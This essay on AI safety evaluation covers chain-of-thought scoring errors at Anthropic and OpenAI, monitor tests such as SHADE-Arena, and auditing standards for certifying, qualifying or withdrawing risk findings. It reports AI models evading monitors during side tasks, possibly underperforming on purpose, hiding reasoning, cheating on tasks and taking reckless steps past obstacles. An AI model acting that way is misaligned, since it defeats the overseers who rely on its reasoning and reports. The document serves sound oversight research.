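Anthropic had to apply similar reasoning to its own earlier work. It found that traffic from an outside supplier of human feedback had run for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons, because it was labeled "internal use". This covered 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. According to a news item carried by Webull, Anthropic found no evidence of misuse. Even so, Anthropic raised its February risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*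 (2026), from ai.rud.is, connects this change with the gap in the filters. According to thezvi, Anthropic worried most that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere. An assumption behind the February rating had proved false, which cast doubt on others that nobody had yet checked.

### Accidental scoring at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026 describes the technical error that affected about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The code that calculates rewards had access to the chain of thought in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the code passed the chain of thought to a preference model, an AI model that scores answers.

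Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thought the error could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. It still rated the overall risk from the model "very low, but higher than for previous models". Whether that rating survives depends on how much Anthropic relied on the chain of thought to reach it.

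Redwood Research thought that Anthropic did not rely much on reading the model's reasoning, and the update largely supports this view. Anthropic wrote that reading a model's reasoning is not, in general, a reliable way to detect whether the model is attempting something harmful. It relied on the narrower claim that if a subject doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning text, the model is probably not thinking about it in many successive steps. Without the text, the model has to think within single passes through its neural network, which limits how elaborate a plan can become.

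Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it was not hiding useful information in the exact wording. Anthropic also ran SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to carry out a side task without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview wrote long chains of thought, it went undetected in about 3.8 per cent of cases, up from roughly zero for earlier models. In another test, it could not reliably keep a password secret over long conversations.

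These results survive the scoring error because Anthropic measured the trained model directly. If the scoring had made the model better at keeping secrets, the improvement should show up in the test scores, and the rise to 3.8 per cent may partly reflect this. Anthropic acknowledged other weaknesses in the tests. They put the secret in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to keep than a hidden aim would be, and Anthropic could not rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose.

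Anthropic also monitored the chain of thought when its own staff used the model. On SHADE-Arena, however, the current monitor flagged 94 per cent of side-task attempts when the model wrote no extended reasoning and 97 per cent when it did, so at least on that test, the monitor could rely mostly on the model's actions.

Two other parts of the argument are more vulnerable to the error. Anthropic had moderate confidence that the model had no unknown dangerous tendencies, partly because it doubted that a consistently misaligned model could keep its aims secret throughout the assessment. But scoring the chain of thought can train that ability. Anthropic also drew some reassurance from its earlier models, which had shown no warning signs of hidden aims after release. However, the same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6, the immediate predecessor. If the error could have hidden warning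 signs in both models, the evidence from each is weaker, and the two pieces of evidence are not independent.

The error may also have distorted judgements about intent. Mythos Preview occasionally took reckless measures to get past obstacles, and Anthropic had no evidence linking this to a hidden aim. Redwood Research points out that a misleading chain of thought may cause observers to conclude wrongly that a model didn't mean to behave badly. A team reviewing its findings should therefore mark every claim about why a model did something, as well as every claim that the team found nothing.

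Anthropic's August report revised the numbers. As thezvi quotes it, Anthropic now estimated the share of training episodes with exposed chains of thought as follows:

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The new figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8 per cent, possibly because the August estimates cover only exposed episodes that Anthropic later trained on. The August estimates also correct an easy misreading of the April figure, which Redwood Research had applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well in its review of OpenAI's error.

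thezvi describes the August figures as lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had previously believed it had removed almost all the sources of exposure, only to discover more. According to Webull, its new controls aim to bring the share below 0.1 per cent.

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error mattered. By August, on thezvi's reading, it believed that the exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, as the SHADE-Arena results reflected, but saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. A team that had marked a finding about this model "unsupported" in April would have had to revisit it in August.

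The August report also stated more clearly how its claims depend on one another. Its first main claim was that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. thezvi thought the claim was probably true for now but was sceptical of the evidence, since a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise a test and hide them. He read the argument as assuming that Anthropic detects misalignment mainly through reasoning traces. Redwood Research's remark that Anthropic relied little on these traces was about the April document, and researchers should not assume without checking that it applies to the August report.

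### OpenAI's disclosure and Redwood Research's review

When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic, it congratulated OpenAI on apparently having kept such pressure off its models' chains of thought. But in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed a similar error. It had built a system to detect automatically when training scored the chain of thought, ran the system on past training, and found that some graders had been able to read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts.

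OpenAI concluded that the scoring was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on how well people could monitor the models. Redwood Research saw an early draft and mostly agreed. One piece of evidence was that seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the scores graders gave. Another was that a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the measure was unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Outsiders can try the measure because *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) released most of the datasets and the code for calculating it.

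Together these results are evidence against a large effect. They are less informative about a small one, which may still matter in a very long training run. OpenAI had compared graders that saw the chain of thought with graders that did not. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders that never saw it but had slightly different instructions. Redwood Research noted that those differently instructed graders might plausibly disagree 3 per cent of the time, in which case the comparison could miss a 1 per cent change caused by reading the chain of thought.

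Redwood Research then estimated how much training such a change could affect, supposing a run of ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the run, and seeing the chain of thought changed 1 per cent of its scores, the change would still affect 1.5 billion tokens. That could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability breaks down. OpenAI knows the run's real size but treats it as commercially sensitive, and Redwood Research called it the most important fact missing from the post.

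The monitorability measure could also miss the loss of a rare warning sign. In Redwood Research's hypothetical example, a model stops mentioning power-seeking aims. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

OpenAI had partial evidence on whether the error was large enough to matter. In experiments, it had deliberately trained on the chain of thought and looked for changes in particular properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments scored more samples than the error had affected in any released model. Redwood Research found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested. But training may change other properties faster, so Redwood wanted OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare mentions of misaligned aims.

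The reviewer judged that OpenAI's investigation had removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused him. He put the chance that scoring had made the models suppress mentions of misaligned goals, or of something similarly worrying, at perhaps 3 per cent. Even in that case, he thought a model attempting something damaging would probably still reveal it in its reasoning. Scoring does more harm to a search for hidden aims than to monitoring for harmful acts in progress. The invented team was searching 500 ordinary tasks for hidden aims, so it has less reason to be reassured than the developer's own monitoring staff.

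The reviewer's verdict depended heavily on what he did about the facts OpenAI had not provided. He described three ways of treating them:

- **Assume the best.** The missing facts probably support OpenAI's conclusion. On this basis the post looked very reasonable.
- **Ignore undefended evidence.** Only what OpenAI had shown counts, and statements that something was fine, without evidence, count for nothing. The post then looked somewhat worse. This was closest to the approach he took.
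- **Assume the worst.** OpenAI may have chosen what to report in order to persuade. The post was then "absolutely not convincing".

OpenAI added answers to his most important questions after seeing the first version of his review, so it could fill some of the gaps once someone pointed them out. An evaluator should say which approach she used, because readers who see only her verdict can't tell how much of it rests on trust. In the invented case, ignoring undefended evidence seems the right starting point. The team has just learned that one of the contact's unsupported statements was wrong, so it's hard to assume the best about the others, but the team has seen no sign of selective reporting to justify assuming the worst.

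Redwood Research's review names GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, which is a reason to ask OpenAI whether its scan covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier model. The review does not show that the assurance METR received about that model was false. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had access to raw chains of thought from the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report's readers would need to know whether any of those models had gone through accidental scoring, and which conclusions drew on their reasoning.

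Even if the answer about scoring is reassuring, a chain of thought can become unreliable in other ways. Redwood Research thought it very plausible that two of them mattered more than OpenAI's error. Training that rewards only a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and models that learn from the output of earlier models can inherit their habits. Anthropic reported a case of the second. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, in a line going back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If the invented developer shows that its grader scored only a handful of attempts, the team still has to measure how often its monitor catches a dangerous model before returning to the 1.1 per cent figure.

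## Deciding whether the work can still be certified

While the team waits for that measurement, the board and the bank still hold a report concluding that there is no significant risk of concealed sabotage. The team has to decide whether it can keep telling them to rely on that report. Judging by the earlier figures, the model is still probably harmless, but that may not be enough for the board's decision.

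### What certifying adds to a result

The team could make three different claims about the same 500 tasks:

- It could report a result: "We read 500 chains of thought and found no plan to sabotage anything."
- It could vouch for a method: "We ran the search as we had described it in advance."
- It could certify: "The board may rely on this search when it decides whether to release the model."

The result and the claim about method are still true despite the news about assurance B. But the news undermines the certificate, which is also a claim that the evidence is good enough for the board's decision.

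Readers easily mistake a result for a certificate. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a short audit, in which auditors spend three weeks querying a system and find no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Taken literally, this only reports what the auditors found, but a customer may well conclude that there is no need to worry.

How strong evidence needs to be depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that someone testing a drug for a lethal ingredient needs to be surer of the answer than someone testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge how serious a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can state probabilities and leave the decision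 to others. The team could do this by giving the board its 7.2 per cent estimate and the reasoning behind it. That would be honest and useful, but it would be a report rather than a certification. A team that certifies makes the judgement Jeffrey wanted to leave to others, so it needs to know what the decision is and how serious a mistake would be.

A certificate for one decision therefore doesn't carry over to another. The board was deciding whether to release a programming model, but the bank lets that model edit payment software, where a single concealed fault could misdirect customers' money. The team never assessed that use, and it should say so whatever it decides about the rest.

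### The argument against certifying

The case against certifying the report has four steps:

1. To certify a piece of work is to tell others that they may rely on it for a stated decision.
2. A team may say this only if it has adequate evidence about the system the decision concerns.
3. If the team knows that a load-bearing assumption is false, it no longer has that evidence.
4. So it cannot certify the work until it has replaced the evidence.

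Many reports include a disclaimer that they are for information only, so the team might object that it never told anyone to rely on its work. The disclaimer does turn a certificate into a report if the team means it, but it is not credible if the team wrote the report for a release decision and knows that the board used it.

Timothy Williamson holds that a person must know something to be entitled to assert it, while Jennifer Lackey holds that it must be reasonable for the person to believe it. The choice between these standards matters for judging the original report, which the team had reason to believe but did not know to be true. It doesn't affect whether the team can still certify the work, because without B their evidence meets neither standard.

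All experts depend on testimony. If teams could rely only on evidence they had checked themselves, nobody could certify anything. John Hardwig made this point in 1985 using a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He concluded that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think someone else has the evidence.

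Hardwig was right, so the evidence in step 2 has to include testimony from people in a position to know. But that testimony is a good reason only until something counts against it. In a later paper (1991), Hardwig wrote that its reliability depends on the speaker being truthful, competent, conscientious and aware of the limits of her own knowledge. The developer's contact seems to have been truthful, but she didn't realise that she knew only the company's policy. Hardwig's argument supports the team's decision to trust her at the time, but not relying on her answer now.

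A finding may have enough support without the false assumption. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it counted an attempt as a failure if the model had cheated. Counting those attempts as successes raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which would not have changed METR's conclusions. Leaving out seven faulty tasks gave 3 hours 28 minutes. If METR turned out to be wrong about the cheating, it would have to correct a number but could keep its judgement of the risk.

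The invented team might find similar support. Sabotage requires means, motive and opportunity, so strong evidence that any one of them is missing would be enough. If the team confirmed from access logs that the model cannot change the developer's code unsupervised, it could certify that the code is safe from such changes, whatever the model's motives. This would not help the bank, which has given the model a separate opportunity for sabotage.

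B, the assumption that nobody had ever scored the chain of thought, was also stronger than the search required, since a single scored attempt would make it false. The search requires only that scoring has not taught the model to leave its plans out of the chain of thought. The discovery doesn't disprove this, but it removes the team's reason for believing it. Step 3 should therefore state that a team loses its evidence when it loses the only support for an assumption that the evidence depends on.

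The certificate still fails in this version of the case, but it is easier to repair. The developer would have to show that the scoring had little effect, which may be possible even if it can't show that the scoring had no effect. For OpenAI's models, Redwood Research proposed taking the average difference between the rewards given by graders that saw the chain of thought and graders that didn't, and dividing it by the ordinary spread in rewards. The developer in this example could calculate the same figure from its logs.

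Refusing to certify may leave the board with only the developer's own assessment. Someone might argue that a slightly overconfident certificate from outsiders would do more good, since it would at least keep them involved. Rudner's point also applies to withholding a certificate, which can do harm too. For example, customers might stay with an older model that is easier for attackers to manipulate.

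Such harms can properly affect how much evidence the board demands, but they don't add to the evidence. Heather Douglas, who has written at length on values in science, argues that the consequences of error may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a conclusion to be true is no reason to believe it. A team that certified its work because it feared losing access would be treating that fear as evidence.

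The team cannot truthfully certify the overall conclusion for now, but it can give the board a limited statement of what still holds, what is missing and what would fill the gap. The board could use this statement to decide where to add its own checks, such as human review of everything the model writes.

### Conditional conclusions

In a conditional conclusion, researchers state that a finding holds if named assumptions are true. METR gave several in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged that further development over six months would pose low risk "if trends hold", but said it could not rule out a break in the trend caused by an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. It also assumed that OpenAI's statements were true. These conclusions were honest because METR didn't know whether the conditions would hold and told readers which ones to watch.

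Suppose the invented team had written, "If no grader scored the chain of thought, there is no significant risk of concealed sabotage." The team could repeat this sentence today without saying anything false, because it is conditional, but doing so would mislead the board. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect a speaker to give the relevant information she has. If a driver knows the bridge is closed but says "we'll be there by six if the bridge is open," her passengers will believe it may be open. Likewise, the board would think the scoring was still an open question. The team should instead write, "Our conclusion assumed that no grader scored the chain of thought. We now know that one did."

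A and C are still open, so the team can keep using them as conditions. But stating them without comment would suggest that the team has no particular reason to doubt them, and it now does. The team should add that the contact who gave these two assurances also gave the one that proved false.

Conditions also tend to get lost when others repeat a result. The bank may quote "no significant risk" from a summary that leaves out the list of assurances. The team can make this less likely by putting the condition in the same sentence as the conclusion.

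Brundage and colleagues would make a certificate conditional on the model version, safety configuration and deployment named in it. The certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade after a material change, though they concede that nobody yet agrees on how large a change should trigger a new review. A false assurance is an easier case than a gradual change, because the condition never held, so the certificate was never valid.

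### The opinions open to a financial auditor

Financial auditors have fixed forms for telling readers how far they may rely on a document. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free from material misstatement (errors large enough to matter to readers). She gives an "unmodified" opinion if she is satisfied, and otherwise follows IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705 (Revised)*, which many countries have adopted. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, publishes the Irish version, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026).

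Her choice depends on whether she has found a misstatement or only lacks the evidence to rule one out, and on whether the effects are "pervasive". Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items in the accounts, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern a disclosure that is fundamental to readers' understanding.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
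|---|---|---|
| The auditor has found a misstatement. | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence. | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a named problem. In an adverse opinion, she says that the accounts as a whole do not present the company's finances fairly. In a disclaimer, she declines to give an opinion and explains why.

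An auditor who has found an error writes "except for the effects of" the matter, and one who lacks evidence writes "except for the possible effects of" it. In a disclaimer, she says only that the company engaged her to audit the accounts, not that she has audited them. IAASA rules out the phrase "subject to" in a qualified opinion because it isn't clear or forceful enough. A conditional conclusion can be too weak for the same reason, since a hurried reader may treat the condition as a formality.

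The invented team hasn't found that the model sabotages anything, so an adverse opinion about the model would overstate what the team found. An adverse opinion would suit, for example, a review of a developer's safety report that stated B as a fact and relied on it throughout. The team has a gap in its evidence about motive, and because the overall conclusion depends on that evidence, the gap is pervasive and calls for a disclaimer. One gap can be enough. The standard's sample reports include a disclaimer issued because evidence was missing about a single element of the accounts. But an auditor who can't carry out one check has no gap if a different check gives her enough evidence, which matches the reply to step 3.

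An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. Unless the law requires it, she also may not discuss other important matters from the audit, since this could make the accounts look more credible than they are. But she must still describe any other problem she knows of that would have led her to modify her opinion. The invented team should likewise mention the 12 faults that got past the reviewer but not offer the clean search as reassurance. It can report the search elsewhere, with an estimate of how much evidence it still provides.

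In extremely rare cases an auditor has to disclaim an opinion even though she has enough evidence about each uncertainty separately, because the uncertainties might interact. The invented team has to consider interactions too. A model that has learned to hide its plans is more dangerous if it also has unsupervised access to code, so doubts about both B and C are worse than doubts about either alone.

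Sometimes managers keep the auditor from getting evidence, for example by refusing to let her watch the stock count. She must first ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, she tells the board and looks for other evidence. If she can't find enough and the possible effects on the accounts are pervasive, she withdraws from the audit where the law allows it, and otherwise states that she cannot give an opinion. A research team could follow the same steps if the developer refused to prepare a copy of the model for re-testing.

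Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite ISA 705 as a precedent. The standard is milder. A refusal may raise the auditor's estimate of the risk of fraud, but missing evidence alone does not permit an adverse opinion. This milder rule seems right for AI too, because developers sometimes have good reasons for secrecy and a refusal may reveal little about the model.

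### Unreliable statements and suspicion short of proof

Auditors also collect signed statements from managers (written representations), which are much like a developer's assurances. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018) treats them as necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own. By this rule, an evaluator who had only the developer's word for B would have lacked sufficient evidence even if B had been true. AI evaluators often can't meet this standard. Brundage and colleagues allow for this in the lowest of their four audit levels, where auditors take the company's statements largely at face value.

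When a written representation conflicts with other evidence, the auditor has to investigate. If she can't resolve the conflict, she reconsiders the managers' competence, integrity, ethical values and diligence, then decides how far she can trust their other statements and the evidence in general. The Australian standard-setter, AUASB, sets out the same procedure. An honest mistake can lead to this reassessment, because it covers competence and diligence as well as integrity. In the invented case, the contact's answer raises a question about her diligence, but the team has no evidence so far that anyone was dishonest.

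Doubts about integrity have the most serious consequences. An auditor asks managers to state that they have fulfilled their responsibility for the accounts, and that they have given her all the relevant information and recorded every transaction. If she doubts their integrity so much that she can't rely on these statements, or if they refuse to make them, she must disclaim an opinion on the accounts. *Written representations in an ISA audit*, guidance from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, also explains that doubts about integrity can lead to a disclaimer.

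The rule is strict because no other evidence can replace these statements. An auditor can't tell from the records alone whether managers have handed over everything relevant. METR was in the same position when it relied on OpenAI's word that the company had not held back any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. An evaluator who seriously doubts a developer's honesty on this point loses support for every finding about what the model cannot do.

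IAASA requires only "sufficient doubt" about the managers, not proof that they lied. Suppose an engineer tells the invented team that she thinks the model can change code overnight without supervision. The team hasn't learned that C is false, but it needs a reason to believe C before it can certify the work, and its only reason was a statement that someone inside the company now disputes.

A rumour alone shouldn't block a certificate, because a competitor or an angry employee could then block any of them. So the team should ask how the engineer knows and whether it can see the access logs. If the logs support C, the team can certify the finding about opportunity and record the doubt and its reasons for dismissing it, as auditors must when they accept a statement despite significant concerns about the managers. If nothing settles the matter, the team can ask itself whether it could tell the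 board about the suspicion and still advise the board to rely on the finding. If the board would follow that advice only because it didn't know about the suspicion, the team should not certify.

Researchers can decline to certify the work without accusing anyone. They can write "We could not confirm the developer's statement about access," which is accurate whether or not the statement is true.

### Where the comparison with auditing fails

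Accounting rules define what correct accounts look like. In one of the standard's sample reports, managers have valued their inventory at cost when the rules require the lower of cost and what it would sell for. The auditor can say which rule they broke and how much they overstated profits. No comparable rules define "no significant risk of concealed sabotage". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing the most capable AI systems. Two careful teams could therefore disagree about whether the evidence is adequate even if they agreed about every transcript.

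This makes an auditor's terms less informative when an AI evaluator uses them. A qualified opinion on a company's accounts means that everything outside the exception meets a known standard. Readers of an AI report can't tell what standard the rest has met unless the evaluator states it. The hypothetical team can state its own criterion, such as the board's 2 per cent limit on the chance of a dangerous tendency, and say who chose it. Readers can then check the certificate against that criterion, though this doesn't show that 2 per cent was the right limit.

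Financial accounts also describe a year that has ended, while a developer can give a model new tools the week after a test. Unlike an auditor's opinion on last year's accounts, an AI certificate therefore needs an expiry date or a list of changes that would end it.

Auditors also have institutional support. An auditor who leaves office at an Irish company generally has to notify the regulator within a month and give the reason. No comparable rule covers AI evaluators in general, so an evaluator who withdrew quietly would look like one whose contract had ended. Before issuing a modified opinion, an auditor shows the board the proposed wording so that the board can correct facts and the auditor can confirm any disagreements, but the standard doesn't give the board a veto. By contrast, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An evaluator who needs such approval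 can't promise that a disclaimer would reach readers.

### Whether the team may certify its own repaired work

The original team is the obvious one to repair the study, because its members know which tasks behaved oddly and which transcripts were hard to judge. A new team might need weeks to learn this.

But they would also be marking their own work. Accountants call this a self-review threat in their codes of ethics. The team has spent four weeks on the study and put its name to the conclusion, so it has reasons to hope the re-test will pass. That hope can affect small judgements long before anyone writes a conclusion. Douglas describes a dioxin study in which pathologists examined the same rat liver slides on separate occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. The invented team will have borderline transcripts to classify, and this time it knows which classifications would let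 its report stand.

Outsiders can help, as they did when OpenAI investigated its own scoring error. Redwood Research found gaps in the evidence without repeating any experiments, and it argues that AI companies should regularly have outsiders assess whether the companies' evidence for their claims about risk is adequate. An outside reviewer has no stake in the original conclusion but may depend on the developer for facts as much as the first team did.

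It is probably best for the team to run the re-test and for someone else to decide whether the result is good enough. That person shouldn't come from the developer's internal audit staff, whom Brundage and colleagues consider not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors settle their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. In the invented case, the team would record its pass mark before the developer trains the copy with the known harmful tendency. An outsider could then mix transcripts from this copy with ordinary ones and keep the record of which are which, so that the team has to judge each transcript without knowing its source.

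Qualified evaluators are scarce, and the developer may not give another one access. In that case, the team can publish the re-test as a result and say that nobody else has reviewed it. If a mistake in the decision could do serious harm, the team should not also certify the work. The board can still use the result, but it should know that only the people who made the repair have judged it adequate.

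### Four statements for the invented case

Each of these statements fits a different set of facts about the same model.

The first certifies the work after re-testing. The developer trained a copy of the model to plan sabotage and scored it the same way as the original. The team's monitor caught the copy in 93 of 100 separate searches. The team confirmed for itself that it had tested the deployed checkpoint. It also trained the model further to bring out any ability it was holding back, after which 14 of 100 faults got past the reviewer.

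> For the board's decision to release this model, we certify that the chance that it tends towards concealed sabotage is below the board's limit of 2 per cent. A grader scored some of the model's chains of thought during training, so we tested our monitor on a model with the same exposure. The monitor caught 93 of 100 cases, above the pass mark of 82 that we had set in advance. An outside reviewer agrees that this is sufficient. We have not assessed the model for use in payment software.

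The full report would also have to say that the calculation starts from a 10 per cent suspicion and that the trained copy represents only one kind of hidden plan. The outside reviewer has to judge whether the copy is a fair substitute for the dangers that worry the board.

A qualified statement is appropriate if the team has re-tested its monitor with the same success and an outsider has agreed, but nobody has checked whether the model held back when the team told it to hide faults. The evidence about motive can support the overall conclusion but not the stated limit on the model's ability, which matters to customers who are deciding how carefully to review the model's code.

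> For the board's release decision, we maintain that there is no significant risk of concealed sabotage. We qualify this conclusion because training may have affected our estimate of the model's ability. The model got 12 of 100 faults past a reviewer, but it may be able to do better. Customers should not use this figure to decide how much code review they need.

The third is a disclaimer. The team knows that a grader read some chains of thought, but it doesn't know how many or what effect this had, and it has not yet re-tested anything.

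> We express no conclusion on whether there is a significant risk of concealed sabotage. A grader scored some of the model's chains of thought in training. We do not know how far this taught the model to leave its plans out of them, so our search of 500 tasks is not sufficient evidence. This is not a finding that the model is dangerous. When we told it to hide faults in code, it got 12 of 100 past a reviewer.

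Withdrawing the whole report would be justified if assurance A had also proved false, because the team would then have tested a different checkpoint from the one customers use.

> We withdraw our report. Nobody should rely on it for a decision about the released model. The developer has told us that it released a different checkpoint from the one we tested, and that a grader scored chains of thought during training. Our results describe only the checkpoint we tested, and we do not know how far they apply to the released one.

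Given what it knows so far, the invented team should issue the disclaimer and withdraw the original report's overall conclusion. Otherwise, the board and the bank would have one document in which the team says there is no significant risk and another in which it says it cannot tell.

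## Correcting the record with those who relied on the work

The team's decision to withdraw its conclusion doesn't help the board, the bank or anyone else who has already read the report, unless somebody tells them.

### Why the researcher has to speak up

New readers keep finding a report after it is published, and they assume its researchers still hold its conclusions. A customer who opens the hypothetical report next month will think the team sees no significant risk of concealed sabotage, although the team stopped believing this weeks earlier. The team was only mistaken when it published, but if it leaves the report up without a note, it knowingly lets people act on a conclusion it no longer believes.

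The team should correct the record even though the developer caused the error and the team acted in good faith. A correction will take time and may hurt the team's reputation, but it isn't a penalty for doing something wrong. Suppose a manufacturer mislabels a batch of tablets and a pharmacist sells them. The manufacturer is at fault, but the pharmacist has to ring her customers because she knows who bought the tablets and they trusted her. Likewise, the bank relied on the team's name and may never have heard of assurance B. The team also knows which of its findings depended on B, which the developer may not.

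The objection is right that the developer should pay for the re-test. The developer should also correct its own publications and warn the customers it showed the report to. If it does none of this, the bank still needs the warning, and the team is the only other party that can give it.

### The American procedure for auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. PCAOB's *AS 2905* covers facts that already existed when an auditor signed her report but that she learned only afterwards. An earlier version, PCAOB's *AU Section 561* (1972), opens in almost the same words. The auditor's duty begins when she receives information she would have investigated if it had reached her during the audit. She does not have to keep looking for such facts after she signs.

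She first finds out whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed at the date of her report. She discusses it with the client, and with the board of directors if necessary, and asks for help investigating. In the invented case, the contact confirmed within two days that a grader had read some chains of thought. This happened during training, before the team tested the model, so the fact existed when the team published. If the developer had started the scoring later, on a newer checkpoint, the team's report would still be right about the model they tested.

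The auditor then asks whether the fact would have changed her report. It would have changed the team's, because without B the team had no adequate evidence about motive. She also asks whether people are relying on the report, or are likely to, and would think the information important. She takes into account how much time has passed. The team's report is only six weeks old, and the bank is still letting the model edit payment software.

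It can be hard to tell whether anyone still relies on a report. Under a revision to the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, which covers deficiencies found in a finished audit, the inclusion of an auditor's report in a company's most recent required filing is normally evidence that people are relying on it. The revision takes effect on 15 December 2026. An AI evaluator can similarly check whether the developer's current safety documents still cite her work.

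If the answer to both tests is yes, the auditor advises the client to tell the people who rely on the accounts. If the client can work out the effect promptly, it issues revised accounts with a new audit report. If the next accounts are about to appear, it can make the correction there. If the investigation will take a long time, the client tells people not to rely on the old accounts and that revised ones will follow. The invented team is in this last position because the re-test requires a specially trained copy of the model. It should ask the developer to issue a short warning without waiting for the result.

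The auditor must also check that the client has sent the warning. If the client refuses, she tells every board member that it has refused and that she will act herself. Unless her lawyer advises otherwise, she then tells the client that it may no longer attach her report to the accounts. She also notifies the regulators and everyone she knows to be relying on the report. She usually can't identify all the shareholders, so she asks the regulator to help reach them. The invented team has no comparable regulator to ask, but it can put a notice on its own report if its confidentiality agreement allows.

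The auditor's notice describes the new information and how it would have changed her report. It should be precise and factual, without comment on anyone's conduct or motives. If the client has blocked her investigation, she may leave out the details, but only if she believes the accounts are likely to be misleading. She can then say that information has reached her, that the client has not helped to substantiate it, and that nobody should rely on her report if the information is true.

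According to PCAOB's *AI 22* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation"), an auditor still has to investigate after resigning or being dismissed by the client. By the same reasoning, the hypothetical team can't drop the matter just because its contract has ended.

The PCAOB asks the auditor to act "as soon as practicable" and sets no deadlines in days. The following timetable for the invented case counts from the day the team learned that B was false.

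| Day | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Records the wording of B, asks the contact about it and stops sending out the report. |
| 2 | Receives the contact's confirmation and applies the two tests. |
| 3 | Asks the developer to warn its board and customers by day 5. Telephones the bank. |
| 5 | Puts a notice on its own published report. |
| 7 | Asks the board and the bank whether the developer's warning arrived. |
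| 8 | If it did not, tells each board member that the team will send its own. |
| 10 | Writes to everyone it knows to be relying on the report. |
| 60 | Publishes the re-test, or says why it is late. |

The call to the bank on day 3 departs from the auditors' procedure, in which the client has the first chance to speak, because a hidden fault in payment software could misdirect money while the developer is still drafting its warning. The bank can also protect itself easily by having a person review the model's changes for a few weeks. If the danger later turns out to be small, the bank will have lost some staff time.

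### Choosing between a note, a correction, a new version and a retraction

Scientific journals can issue several kinds of notice about a flawed article, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors on which to use. According to COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), a retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish the authors, and an honest error can justify one.

Editors can therefore act before anyone knows who was to blame. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explains that editors judge whether an article is credible, while the authors' institution judges intent and culpability. An editor who is confident that an article is unreliable should not wait for the institution to finish. Likewise, the invented team can withdraw its conclusion before the developer works out why its contact gave the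 wrong answer.

| Form | When it is suitable | Example from the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The error is small and the conclusions stand. | The team read 498 chains of thought, not 500. |
| Note (expression of concern) | There is a substantial and credible concern, but too little information to settle it. | An engineer disputes assurance C, and the team is waiting for the access logs. |
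| Retraction | There is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable. | The team tested a different checkpoint from the one customers use. |
| Retraction with a new version | An honest error changed the conclusions, but the underlying research is valid. | The re-test supports a narrower conclusion. |

The conditions for a correction and a retraction follow Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. *La retractación de artículos científicos* describes the practice in the last row, which comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Journals that follow this practice review the revised article again and publish an explanation of what changed.

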